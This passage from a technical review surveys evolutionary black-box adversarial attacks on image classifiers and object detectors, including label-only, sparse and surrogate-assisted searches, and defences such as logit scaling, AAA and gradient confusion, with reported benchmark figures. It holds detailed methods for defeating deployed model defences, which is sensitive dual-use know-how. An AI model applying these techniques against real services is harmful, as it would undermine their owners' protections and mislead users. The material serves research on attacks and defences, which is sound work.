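3. The attacker averages their directions, giving more weight to the better ones and reversing those that lost the error.
4. The centre of the population moves in the average direction. If it loses the error, the attacker halves the step until the error returns.
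5. The attacker bisects towards the original again, and goes back to step 2 from the new boundary point.

If the distance hasn't improved after step 5, the attacker retries with smaller steps up to three times and then leaves the centre where it was. Step 3 resembles gradient estimation because it uses the labels of many nearby images to find the direction of the error region. Tajima and Ono compare their algorithm to HopSkipJumpAttack, which estimates the direction of the boundary from random samples.

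Each generation uses at least 144 queries, 26 of them for bisection, so a limit of 30,000 allows about 200 generations. Twenty-six halvings reduce a distance of 10 to less than 0.000001, which is far more precise than the search seems to need. Ten halvings would have reduced the number of queries by about a tenth.

Tajima and Ono ran untargeted attacks on 50 images. The table gives the average L2 distance after 2,000 and 30,000 queries. ViT is a vision transformer. The fractal start replaces the fine detail of the original with that of a computer-generated fractal.

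| Network | EvolBA, noise start | EvolBA, fractal start | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.30 → 3.09 | 16.16 → 2.94 | 16.11 → 3.28 | 75.81 → 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.88 → 3.52 | 17.58 → 3.62 | 19.21 → 3.07 | 65.50 → 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.54 → 1.85 | 13.42 → 1.82 | 50.32 → 31.48 | 75.70 → 2.05 |
| ViT | 28.98 → 3.08 | 21.49 → 3.08 | 21.35 → 3.37 | 72.22 → 3.65 |

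EvolBA finished ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack on three networks, but narrowly on two of them. The much larger gap on Inception-v3 looks like a failure of HopSkipJumpAttack in this set-up, since even the simple Boundary Attack got down to 2.05. The fractal start helped early on, but by 30,000 queries its advantage had disappeared or become very small, although Tajima and Ono call it highly effective.

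### Starting from the original image

An attack that starts from a noisy or unrelated image needs many queries to shrink the distance to the original. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, a 2026 workshop paper by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, presents DACES, an attack that starts from the original image instead. DACES uses the same distance-plus-penalty score with a CMA-ES population of 23.

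This brings back the problem of finding the first success. If every candidate still has the correct label, they all receive the same penalty, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If the penalty is finite, the result is worse than a plateau because candidates are then ranked by distance alone. With a penalty of 1,000, three failures at distances of 2, 3 and 4 score 1,002, 1,003 and 1,004, so selection favours the one that has changed the image least and pulls the population back towards the original.

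DACES avoids this by suspending normal selection at first. It keeps the population centred on the original and widens the noise in each generation until some candidates fool the network. Duwe and colleagues say that one such candidate is enough, but their printed rule continues until fewer than 95% of the labels are correct, which requires two wrong labels out of 23.

DACES also saves queries by using distances, which it can compute without querying the network. At first it queries only the candidate closest to the original, and assumes that if this one still fools the network, the others do too. Once that candidate no longer fools the network, DACES queries about six candidates per generation, and it queries all 23 only when most of those six no longer fool the network. A wrong guess about an unqueried candidate does little harm, because the more distant candidates have little influence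 on the next generation. Duwe and colleagues report that this allowed 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

The tests of untargeted attacks used 200 images per network, 30,000 queries and, for DACES, ten random seeds. The main measure is the area under the curve of distance against queries. Dividing it by 30,000 gives roughly the average L2 distance over the run, so it reflects both early improvement and the final result. CGBA is an attack that bisects along a semicircular path between the original image and a point on the decision boundary, and (1+1)-CMA-ES is the attack by Dong, Su and colleagues.

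| Networks | DACES | (1+1)-CMA-ES | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 7.1 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, average of seven | 4.9 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, average of four | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

DACES had the best average on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The most useful comparison is with (1+1)-CMA-ES, because both attacks score candidates by distance and reject any that the network no longer misclassifies. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, DACES's average distance was roughly half that of (1+1)-CMA-ES, but it did slightly worse on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks. The two attacks differ in population size, starting point and compression, so the ImageNet gap can't be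 attributed to any one of these. Using a population does save time, because a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once. DACES took 25 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 300 for (1+1)-CMA-ES.

### Counting changed pixels

An attacker who wants to change few pixels can score candidates by the number of pixels changed instead of the L2 distance. *An Evolutionary-Based Black-Box Attack to Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) combines evolution with bisection to keep that number small. The attack switches pixels between their values in an image of the target class and in the original until only a few come from the target image, while also limiting the L2 distance.

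*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes SparseEvo, which encodes the same idea as a list of bits, one per pixel. Each pixel comes from the starting image if its bit is 1 and from the original if it is 0, so the attack never has to search for colours. Mutation turns some of the 1s into 0s. In one example, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels was enough to make the model classify a traffic light as a street sign.

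*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) has the same goal but searches differently. The attack restores groups of values to their originals, keeps each restoration only if the model still makes the error, and learns as it runs how large the groups should be. Large groups work well early on, when many changes are unnecessary, but restoring them later usually removes the error. With 1% of values changed on CIFAR-10, RLGPA succeeded in 61% of targeted attacks, against 25% for SparseEvo. With 0.5% changed on ResNet-50, the figures were 75.5% and 29.0%. Both attacks use only the label and try to minimise the number of changes, so the difference comes from how they search.

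### Where the search starts and where it gets stuck

A search that accepts only smaller perturbations that still cause an error can stop at one much larger than necessary. Suppose a network misclassifies an image if one feature changes by at least 3 or another by at least 1. The smallest perturbation that causes an error has length 1. An attack that starts with a large change to the first feature will shrink it to 3 and then stop, because any slightly smaller perturbation no longer causes an error. To reach the smallest one in small steps, it would have to increase the second change to 1 while keeping the first at 3. That perturbation has length √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, and the attack rejects anything longer than 3.

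Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, found many such cases on CIFAR-10 with the Boundary Attack and two gradient-estimation attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT. They call a pair of original and starting images hard if the attack can't bring the L2 distance below 0.9 in 50,000 queries. In one example, the two gradient-estimation attacks could turn a car into a bird with a small change, but made no further progress towards a dog even with 100,000 queries. The best starting image also depended on the attack. Of two dog photographs, one worked better for the Boundary Attack and the other for the other two attacks, so an attacker can't simply pick a good start in advance.

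Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much an attack's final distance from the original image varies with its random start, using a single handwritten digit. From about 400 random starts, Sign-OPT, which uses only labels, ended at distances between 1.36 and 1.55, while Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which has full access to the model, ended between 1.41 and 1.47. Sign-OPT was less reliable, but its best run found a smaller perturbation than any run of the gradient attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the wider spread to label-only attacks moving only along the decision boundary, whereas gradient attacks can also cross it.

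For a model built from decision trees, the spread was much wider, from 0.5 to 1.5, so a single run could overstate the smallest perturbation by a factor of three. Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk by running 30 searches at once, repeatedly dropping the worst and starting new ones in promising directions. They report that this takes about a tenth as many queries as independent restarts.

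## What helps a search that is stuck on a plateau?

An attacker whose best score has stopped improving can restart from a new random population, but that throws away everything the search has found. Most published remedies keep the population and change something else: the space of perturbations, the size of the mutations, the score, or the rule for which candidates survive. Others use a second model to supply starting points or predict scores.

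The attacker can often work out why a search has stalled from scores already computed. If most children score exactly the same as their parents, the search is on a plateau and probably needs larger mutations or a finer-grained score. If most children score worse, the mutations may be too disruptive, or the parents may be at a local optimum. The attacker can't distinguish these cases by tracking only the best score.

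### Evolving a coarse perturbation

Alzantot and colleagues made two changes to GenAttack for ImageNet. The first is to evolve a small perturbation and enlarge it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the small version. They give the small size as 96, which presumably means 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 values in colour, compared with 268,203 for the full 299 by 299 image. An average lies within the range of the values it comes from, so the enlarged perturbation stays within the L-infinity budget.

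A coarse perturbation leaves fewer values to search and can make the score respond more strongly to each mutation. Suppose brightening any one of nine neighbouring pixels by 0.01 lowers the logit margin by 0.001. Brightening all nine together lowers it by 0.009. If each pixel instead changes randomly by plus or minus 0.01, the effects partly cancel, and the margin typically moves by only 0.003 in either direction. The larger change is less likely to disappear when a service rounds its probabilities.

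Searching a coarse space assumes that neighbouring pixels affect the margin in similar ways. If their effects have opposite signs, the effects of a shared change cancel out, and the coarse space may not contain the fine pattern that would fool the network. The method is also no use to an attacker who may change only a few pixels. Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack's perturbations had a slightly larger L2 distance than those of the NES attack with the same L-infinity budget, which they attribute mainly to the coarse search space.

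### Smaller mutations after a stall

The second change adjusts the mutations during the run. GenAttack counts a stall whenever the best candidate's fitness fails to improve for 100 consecutive generations. If k is the number of stalls so far, the mutation rate ρ and the mutation range α are

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ)

Here ρ is the chance that a value mutates, and α is the largest change from one mutation as a fraction of the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.05, the search goes through these settings:

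| Stalls so far | Mutation rate | Mutation range | Largest change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.0118 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| 16 or more | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

Alzantot and colleagues tested both changes together in targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images. They attacked an ordinary Inception-v3 network and one that had also been trained on perturbations made on other networks.

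| Attack | Ordinary network: success | Median queries | Hardened network: success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 | 6% | 3,584,623 |
| GenAttack without the two changes | 100% | 97,493 | 93% | 163,995 |
| GenAttack with both | 100% | 11,081 | 95% | 21,966 |

The two changes cut the median number of queries about ninefold on the ordinary network and more than sevenfold on the hardened one. The table doesn't separate their effects. The caption says the basic version lacked both changes, but the paper's description of the settings says all the ImageNet experiments adjusted the mutations. If the description is right, the whole improvement came from the coarse perturbation.

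The coarse perturbation probably helped more than the adjusted mutation rate. With a population of six, 11,081 queries allow about 1,850 generations. Reaching the lowest mutation rate takes 16 stalls, or at least 1,600 generations without progress, so a typical successful attack can't have spent long at that rate. A separate plot shows the adjusted rate beating several fixed rates, so the schedule may help too, though some of that benefit could come from starting with a high rate.

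Smaller mutations help when the best candidate is already good and large changes mostly spoil it, but they can make matters worse on a true plateau. If a service rounds its probabilities, narrowing the logit gap by 0.2 may lower the true class's reported probability, while narrowing it by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Halving the mutation size in response to a stall would then remove the only visible sign of progress.

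The detector attack in *Evoattack* does the opposite and mutates more pixels as the generations pass. With typical settings, it changes one pixel per object at first and adds another every 15 generations. After generation 750, it instead changes a percentage of the pixels in the object's box, starting at 1% and growing. For a box of 160 by 200 pixels, the number jumps from 50 to 320 at the switch. The number depends on the generation count, so it also rises when the search is making steady progress.

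In a test on 30 photographs with the detector RetinaNet, this schedule changed 31% fewer pixels on average than a fixed mutation rate. On the images where the attack finished before the switch, it changed 82% fewer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with small mutations on easy images, and the test provides little evidence about whether larger mutations help a stuck search.

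### Changing the weights of the score

TM-EVO, which extends EvoAttack, responds to a stall by changing the fitness function. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues minimise

fitness = w₁·M₁ + w₂·M₂ + w₃·M₃

M₁ is the detector's mean confidence over the original objects. M₂ is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels inside the original boxes. M₃ is the L2 length of the change, divided by the distance from the original to an all-black or all-white image, whichever is further away. Their weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so keeping the change small matters most at first. If the fitness doesn't improve for ten generations, TM-EVO raises w₁ by 5% and lowers the other two by 5%.

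Suppose a barely changed image has a mean confidence of 0.80, and another candidate cuts this to 0.50 by changing 5% of the object pixels, with an M₃ of 0.02. With the starting weights, the barely changed image scores 0.080 and the more promising candidate scores 0.113. Selection favours lower scores, so it favours the barely changed image. If each adjustment is 5% of the current weight, the order reverses after eight stalls, which takes at least 80 generations. If each adjustment is a fixed step of 0.05, the order reverses after two stalls. McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues don't say which they used.

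An attacker who copies this rule also needs to rescore old candidates after each adjustment. The first adjustment raises the barely changed image's score from 0.080 to 0.084, although the image is the same. If the program compared the new score with the old best score, it could record another stall when only the weights had changed. Rescoring takes no queries because the three measurements stay the same.

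The rule works when candidates that lower the detector's confidence rank poorly because of their size penalties. It can't help if M₁ is flat, meaning that every candidate has the same mean confidence. A larger w₁ then adds the same amount to every score, and the penalties still decide the ranking. TM-EVO would keep favouring the smallest perturbation, much as a label-only attack with a finite penalty does before its first success.

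TM-EVO also tries to remove unnecessary noise. After each mutation, it restores some of the changed pixels to their original values, and keeps the restored version if M₁ stays the same while M₂ and M₃ fall. It restores fewer pixels after each stall, reducing the initial probability of 0.3 by 2% at a time. Checking M₁ takes another run of the detector, so comparing methods by generations would understate the number of detector runs TM-EVO needs.

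McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues compared TM-EVO with EvoAttack on ten images, five everyday photographs from COCO and five driving scenes from KITTI. They attacked DETR and Faster R-CNN and repeated each run five times. Both attacks succeeded every time. TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels on average, but its L2 results were mixed:

| Detector | L2 length compared with EvoAttack |
|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | almost identical |
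| DETR, KITTI | 10.2% higher |
| Faster R-CNN, both sets | 30.9% lower on average |

The running times were similar on DETR. On Faster R-CNN, TM-EVO was about 112 seconds faster on COCO and about 112 seconds slower on KITTI.

These results don't show that changing the weights frees a stuck search, because EvoAttack succeeded on all of the same images. Restoring pixels could alone explain most of the drop in the number of changed pixels, and the new penalties could explain some of it. A useful test would be to run TM-EVO with fixed weights and change nothing else.

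### Accepting equal scores

A search can also cross a plateau by *neutral drift*, without any change to how candidates are scored or mutated, if it accepts children that score the same as their parents. For example, suppose five candidates in a row have fitness values of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and a mutation moves one place to the left or right. A search that starts at the left end and accepts only improvements never moves, but one that also accepts ties wanders along the row until it reaches the fourth candidate, which has a better neighbour.

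Drift is slow because nothing guides it. In the example, the better candidate is four places away and the search needs 16 moves on average. At a distance of 40 places, it needs 1,600. A plateau in a space of thousands of pixel values has many more directions to drift in, and it may have no exit that the search can reach within its query limit.

Marmion and colleagues compared four ways of handling ties on artificial problems with 64 bits and tunable plateaus. One search accepted only improvements. Another moved to each equal-scoring candidate it found and explored from there. The remaining two remembered every candidate they had found on the plateau, and either picked one at random to explore next or picked one by a formula:

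priority = r + C·√(log N / n)

Here r measures how well the candidate's neighbours have scored, n is the number of times the search has explored from that candidate, N is the sum of n over all candidates on the plateau, and C sets how strongly the search prefers less-explored candidates. Each of the four methods made 100 runs of 100,000 evaluations and restarted whenever it got stuck.

When each bit's contribution to the score depended on at least four other bits, both methods with a memory beat the two without one. The formula never did significantly worse than random choice, and often did about the same. With only two interacting bits, the results were mixed, and accepting only improvements did best in one setting. Remembering the plateau seems to matter more than choosing cleverly within it, at least on these problems. The formula also works only when neighbours have different scores,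 because in the middle of a completely flat region every candidate has the same r.

GenAttack already allows drift because it keeps only the best candidate, replaces the rest with new children, and gives candidates with equal fitness the same chance of becoming parents. Differential evolution also allows drift if a child replaces its parent whenever it is at least as good. A hard budget on perturbation size preserves ties in fitness, but a size penalty blocks drift by breaking them in favour of smaller perturbations.

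### Keeping the best candidate for every class

Drift keeps a population moving, but its members may still resemble one another. A larger population offers more variety. When Alzantot and colleagues tried different sizes on 20 images, larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries, so the team chose a population of six.

In their 2014 study of fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues kept variety by storing a champion for every class, the image with the highest probability found so far for that class. At each step, their algorithm mutates a random champion and runs the network once on the result. The new image replaces the champion of every class for which it scores a higher probability. Suppose the champions for "zebra" and "barber's pole" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. If a mutated copy of the zebra champion scores 0.20 for zebra and 0.08 for barber's pole, it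 replaces only the barber's pole champion.

MAP-Elites is an algorithm for mapping good solutions across the search space, instead of returning a single best one (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which uses it to explore sounds, explains that storing the best solution in each cell of a grid keeps the search from collapsing to one peak. According to Dong and colleagues, researchers now use related methods to find prompts that make AI systems fail in different ways.

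Nguyen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that this variety overcomes plateaus. They say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, and that they chose MAP-Elites because it takes less computation. They don't show the data for that comparison.

The image representation made a much larger difference. In one version, each of an image's 196,608 colour values mutated independently. In the other, a small network took a pixel's position and returned its colour, so a single mutation could add symmetry or a repeated pattern to the whole picture. On an ImageNet classifier, the median confidence over all classes was 21.59% for the first version after 20,000 generations and 88.11% for the second after 5,000.

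Part of this gap may come from the mutation schedule. The mutation rate for the independent values started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues mention no lower limit. If there was none, the average mutation would have changed less than one colour value after 15,000 generations, and by the end only about one child in fifty would have differed from its parent. GenAttack sets lower limits on the mutation rate and range, which prevents mutations from becoming this rare.

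Closely related classes can help or hinder each other. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the same kind of image often scored well for several types of lizard or small dog, so an image evolved for one class was a good starting point for the others. But the probabilities add up to one, so an image that looks equally like two breeds of dog can't get a high confidence for either. Confidence was unusually low for dogs and cats, which have many classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this competition as one explanation. Another possible explanation is that the network had been trained on more pictures of dogs and cats, which made it harder to fool with them.

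In an untargeted attack, keeping a champion for each wrong class would protect promising candidates from class drift, since a candidate leaning towards "bear" wouldn't have to compete with one leaning towards "dog". The method suits targeted attacks less well, because with a thousand classes and parents picked at random, only one child in a thousand would descend directly from the target's champion. It also needs the full list of probabilities, so a service that returns only the top five would leave most classes without a score. The 2014 results may not carry over to small perturbations, because fooling images don't have to stay close to an original.

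### Starting from another model's perturbations

An attacker who owns a similar network can attack it first and use the results as the initial population, as Liang and colleagues did in their attack on detectors. This helps because adversarial inputs made for one network often *transfer*, which means they also fool another. The new search may start with an input that already fools the target, or at least with candidates whose scores differ.

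Nguyen and colleagues measured how often their fooling images transferred between ImageNet networks. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, an average of 64.4% of the images evolved on one got the same label from the other, but only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. Transfer was much lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. With a thousand classes, even these rates are far above chance.

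A perturbation made on the attacker's own network can be a useful starting point even if it fails to fool the network under attack. For example, it might raise the target class's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is large enough to show in a rounded score. Starting this way works best when the two networks are similar. If all the starting perturbations come from one network, they may share the same weakness and leave the population with little variety.

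A defender can train a network specifically against transferred perturbations. Alzantot and colleagues attacked one such network with GenAttack, which started from random noise and still reached its target on 95% of the images, using about twice as many queries as on the ordinary network. Such training can make transferred perturbations useless as starting points while leaving the network vulnerable to a direct search. An attacker can guard against this by filling part of the first generation with transferred perturbations and the rest with noise.

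### Predicting scores with a surrogate

A second model can also replace some of the queries. In *surrogate-assisted* evolution, the attacker trains a model that needs little compute on the candidates and scores collected so far. The attacker uses it to predict the scores of many new children and queries the real network only for the most promising ones, then adds their real scores to the training data.

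Suppose 5% of children improve on their parents. If the attacker queries ten at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one improvement. If the surrogate can pick out a group in which 20% are improvements, the chance rises to about 89% for the same ten queries. The surrogate has to rank the children well for this to work, but it doesn't have to predict their exact scores.

A surrogate trained only on the attack's own scores can't guide the search off a plateau, because if every score in its training data is the same, it will predict that score for every child. It may also need more data than the attack provides. Without further assumptions, GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries would supply too few examples to determine even a linear model of its coarse perturbation, which has 27,648 values. Selection also favours children that the surrogate overrates, so the attacker has to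 keep checking the surrogate's predictions with real queries.

A full substitute network, trained on similar images or to imitate the network under attack, can also help a stuck search. It returns unrounded logits, so it can rank two children even when the real service reports 0.00 for both. This ranking is a guess at how the real network would rank them. Alzantot and colleagues warn that the two networks may not match and that training a substitute for a large model is expensive.

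There is little direct evidence for surrogate-assisted fitness in attacks on image models. In their survey, Dong and colleagues recommend surrogates in general terms for searches whose evaluations take a lot of computation. They also cite a related method for evolving network designs that replaces some robustness tests with ones that take less computation. When they compare representative evolutionary attacks, they mention compressed perturbations and special starting images, but no learned predictor of fitness. One reason may be that many published attacks run on the researchers' own copy of the network, where a query already takes little computation. A surrogate would be more useful against a service that charges for each query or limits their number.

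## What happens when the scores are noisy or deliberately misleading?

If a network's owner randomises its inputs or outputs, the same image can get a different score each time, and selection starts to favour candidates with lucky scores. Suppose 25 candidates are equally good and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters every score. On average, the top-scoring candidate will seem about 0.2 better than it is. Differential evolution normally scores a candidate once and keeps it until a child scores at least as well. Children inherit the parent's perturbation, but their scores get fresh noise, so a parent with a lucky score can block children that are truly better.

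GenAttack limits the damage from noisy scores because its published algorithm queries the whole population again in every generation, including the best candidate from the previous one. A score that is too high by chance therefore lasts for only one generation, although a better candidate may already have been lost by then.

### The price of averaging

The obvious remedy is to query each candidate several times and average the scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n queries has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To separate two candidates whose true scores are Δ apart by two standard errors, the attacker needs

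n = 8σ²/Δ²

For σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, n is 200 queries per candidate. With one query each, the worse candidate would rank ahead 44% of the time, compared with about 2% with 200 queries each. At 200 queries per candidate, a population of 25 would use 5,000 queries per generation. Halving the gap between the candidates quadruples the number of queries needed.

An attacker can use adaptive sampling to save queries on easy comparisons. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) describes this method, which evaluates two candidates a few times and adds more evaluations only until the difference between their scores is clear.

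The attacker can also spend the extra queries on testing more candidates instead of retesting the same ones. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) calls this implicit averaging. With 1,024 evaluations, the options range from testing 1,024 candidates once each to testing four candidates 256 times each. Theory favours the larger population on simple bowl-shaped landscapes, but this may not hold on other problems.

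Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, question whether repeated evaluations help. They analysed a (1+1) algorithm whose score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of n bits. With probability q, noise flips one random bit before scoring. An algorithm that rescores the parent at every comparison stays efficient only if q is of the order of (log n)/n² or smaller. They prove that an algorithm that keeps the parent's first score needs about n² steps for any fixed q below 1, much as it would without noise. A parent with a luckily high score can still be replaced by a child that is truly that good, whereas each rescoring of a good parent risks giving it a low score and replacing it with a worse child.

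This result may not carry over to attacks, where noise can affect every score and true improvements can be tiny. If an attack scores 1,000 equally good candidates with a noise level of 0.1, the best stored score would be about 0.32 better than that candidate's true score, which may be far more than one mutation can gain.

### GenAttack against a randomised defence

Alzantot and colleagues used GenAttack against a CIFAR-10 network protected by total variance minimisation. This defence randomly drops half of an image's pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, so the scores change from query to query. GenAttack queried each candidate 32 times and used the average score as its fitness, which makes the noise about 5.7 times smaller.

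The attack reached its target on 70% of the images, with a median of 188,416 queries (5,888 × 32). That exceeds the stated limit of 100,000 queries for the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the limit probably applied to candidates rather than queries. Without the defence, the median was 804 queries, with an L-infinity budget a third as large (0.05 instead of 0.15). Alzantot and colleagues report no runs with fewer than 32 repeats, so we don't know whether GenAttack needed that many.

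Noise also makes success harder to define. Alzantot and colleagues counted a success only if the network gave the target label three times in a row. A candidate that gets this label 30% of the time would have a 2.7% chance of passing such a test. If the attack tested one such candidate in each of 100 generations, the chance of at least one passing would be about 94%. Some of the successes may therefore fail on later queries.

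The defence cut the network's accuracy on honest users' unmodified images from 80% to 40%, although retraining the network on reconstructed images can reduce this loss.

### Changing the scores but not the label

A defender can alter the scores without changing the network's decisions. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals changes each by at most 0.005, which few users would notice, but it creates plateaus where the attacker's fitness function gives different candidates the same score. Returning only the label removes the confidence scores for all users, and the attacker can still use a label-only attack.

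Other defences add noise to the input or the logits, but this sometimes changes the label. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid the problem by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number m, drawn afresh for each query. This raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power m:

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ

The order of the classes stays the same, but the confidence can change greatly. With m between 0.5 and 10, the panda probability of 0.867 from the first section could become anything from 0.665 to almost 1. A candidate with a logit margin of 2.0 would appear closer to an error than one with a margin of 1.8 about 44% of the time.

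Users who rely on the confidences need them to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows this error for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, along with the success rate of Square Attack against it with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The undefended network had a calibration error of 2.68%.

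| Defence | Accuracy lost | Calibration error | Success: 1,000 candidates, 1 query each | 1,000 candidates, 10 queries each | Up to 10,000 queries, no averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 points | 3.02% | 56.76% | 82.70% | 89.84% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 points | 4.54% | 57.01% | 74.17% | 79.02% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 points | 2.63% | 56.51% | 69.91% | 66.19% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 4.01% | 40.48% | 55.48% | 59.85% |
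| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 4.48% | 36.34% | 42.53% | 43.05% |

Averaging ten queries per candidate helped the attacker against every defence. But using the same 10,000 queries to test new candidates worked about as well, and slightly better in four of the five rows. The two experiments used different samples of images, so the small differences mean little, but the results give no reason to prefer averaging.

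The widest scaling harms users more than its calibration error of 4.48% suggests. The network is wrong on 4.47% of the test images, so it would have almost exactly this calibration error if it reported near certainty for every image. With m usually in the hundreds, it does roughly that, and users can no longer tell from the confidences which answers to doubt.

### Making progress look like failure

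Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced a defence, AAA, that misleads the attacker systematically. It divides the logit margin into intervals of length 6 and reverses the direction of progress inside each one. In the linear version, a true margin L inside an interval with midpoint c becomes

reported margin = 2c − L

*Dashed Line Defense* uses intervals of the same length but cuts each into narrow stripes. The reported margin moves in the right direction in half of the stripes and in the wrong direction in the others, and it jumps between them. This is how the two formulas change some example margins:

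| True logit margin | 7 | 5 | 4.9 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, linear | 11 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 8.5 | 0.3 | 5.23 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.15 |

As an attack reduces the true margin from 5 to 0.5, the margin AAA returns rises steadily from 1 to 5.5, so a search that minimises the returned margin would reject every step.

AAA also adjusts the confidences to improve their calibration. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46%. The undefended network received no such adjustment, so the lower error doesn't show that reversing the scores is harmless. Individual confidences can also be misleading even when the average error is low. With two classes, the dashed-line formula turns margins of 5 and 4.9 into confidences of 57% and 99.5%, although the network is about 99% confident in both cases.

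Attackers who know about AAA can partly undo it by changing how they use the scores. *Dashed Line Defense* tested Square Attack with three such changes, including reversing the direction of the search after a stall and sometimes accepting worse candidates. The table shows the accuracy of the network RegNet-Y after up to 2,500 queries, on 1,000 ImageNet images it had classified correctly.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Most damaging version |
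|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, linear | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, sine-shaped | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

Linear AAA looked best against the ordinary attack but was the weakest of the four defences against an attacker who adapted. Chen and colleagues designed the sine-shaped version to resist such attackers, but reversing the search after each stall removed much of its protection too.

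### The gradient-confusion defence

Javeri and colleagues take account of how the pixels affect the scores. For each query, their defence works as follows.

1. It computes the network's probabilities and the true gradient of the gap between the top two classes, which the attacker can't see.
2. It looks for substitute probabilities that would suggest a direction of improvement as different as possible from the true one. The absolute changes to the probabilities should add up to at most 0.5.
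3. It rescales the substitutes to sum to one. If the top class has changed, it swaps two probabilities to restore the original label.

To save time on ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling. It makes the network about 15% slower. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated queries reveals nothing new.

Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, a random search accepts a bad step or rejects a good one with a probability of at least θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true and suggested directions. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, so at least 14% to 16% of decisions would be wrong. For AAA, the angle soon settled at about 8° to 10°, which gives a lower bound of 4% to 6%. The defence makes the scores less reliable but doesn't usually reverse them. On ten ImageNet images, the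 average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, below the 90° beyond which the scores would point the attacker away from an error.

The next table gives attack success rates on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, and BruSLeAttack changes a limited number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Random scaling | AAA, sine-shaped | Gradient confusion |
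|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.38% | 80.52% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.76% | 24.92% | 12.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 98.97% | 66.49% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| BruSLeAttack, L0 | 79.78% | 82.90% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% |

Gradient confusion was less dominant on ImageNet. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack with an L-infinity budget from 97.90% to 33.83%, while AAA reduced it to 26.74%. When attackers adapted by reversing direction, their success rate rose to 40.53% against AAA but fell to 30.12% against gradient confusion.

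This protection gives honest users less accurate confidences. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the changes to each image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average and at most 1.25, though the intended limit was 0.5. Rescaling after the search may explain the excess. A total change of 0.58 moves 0.29 of the probability between classes, enough to turn a confidence of 0.90 into 0.61. Random scaling and AAA changed the probabilities less, by 0.33 and 0.28 on average. Javeri and colleagues report no calibration error, so we can't tell how well the altered confidences match the network's accuracy.

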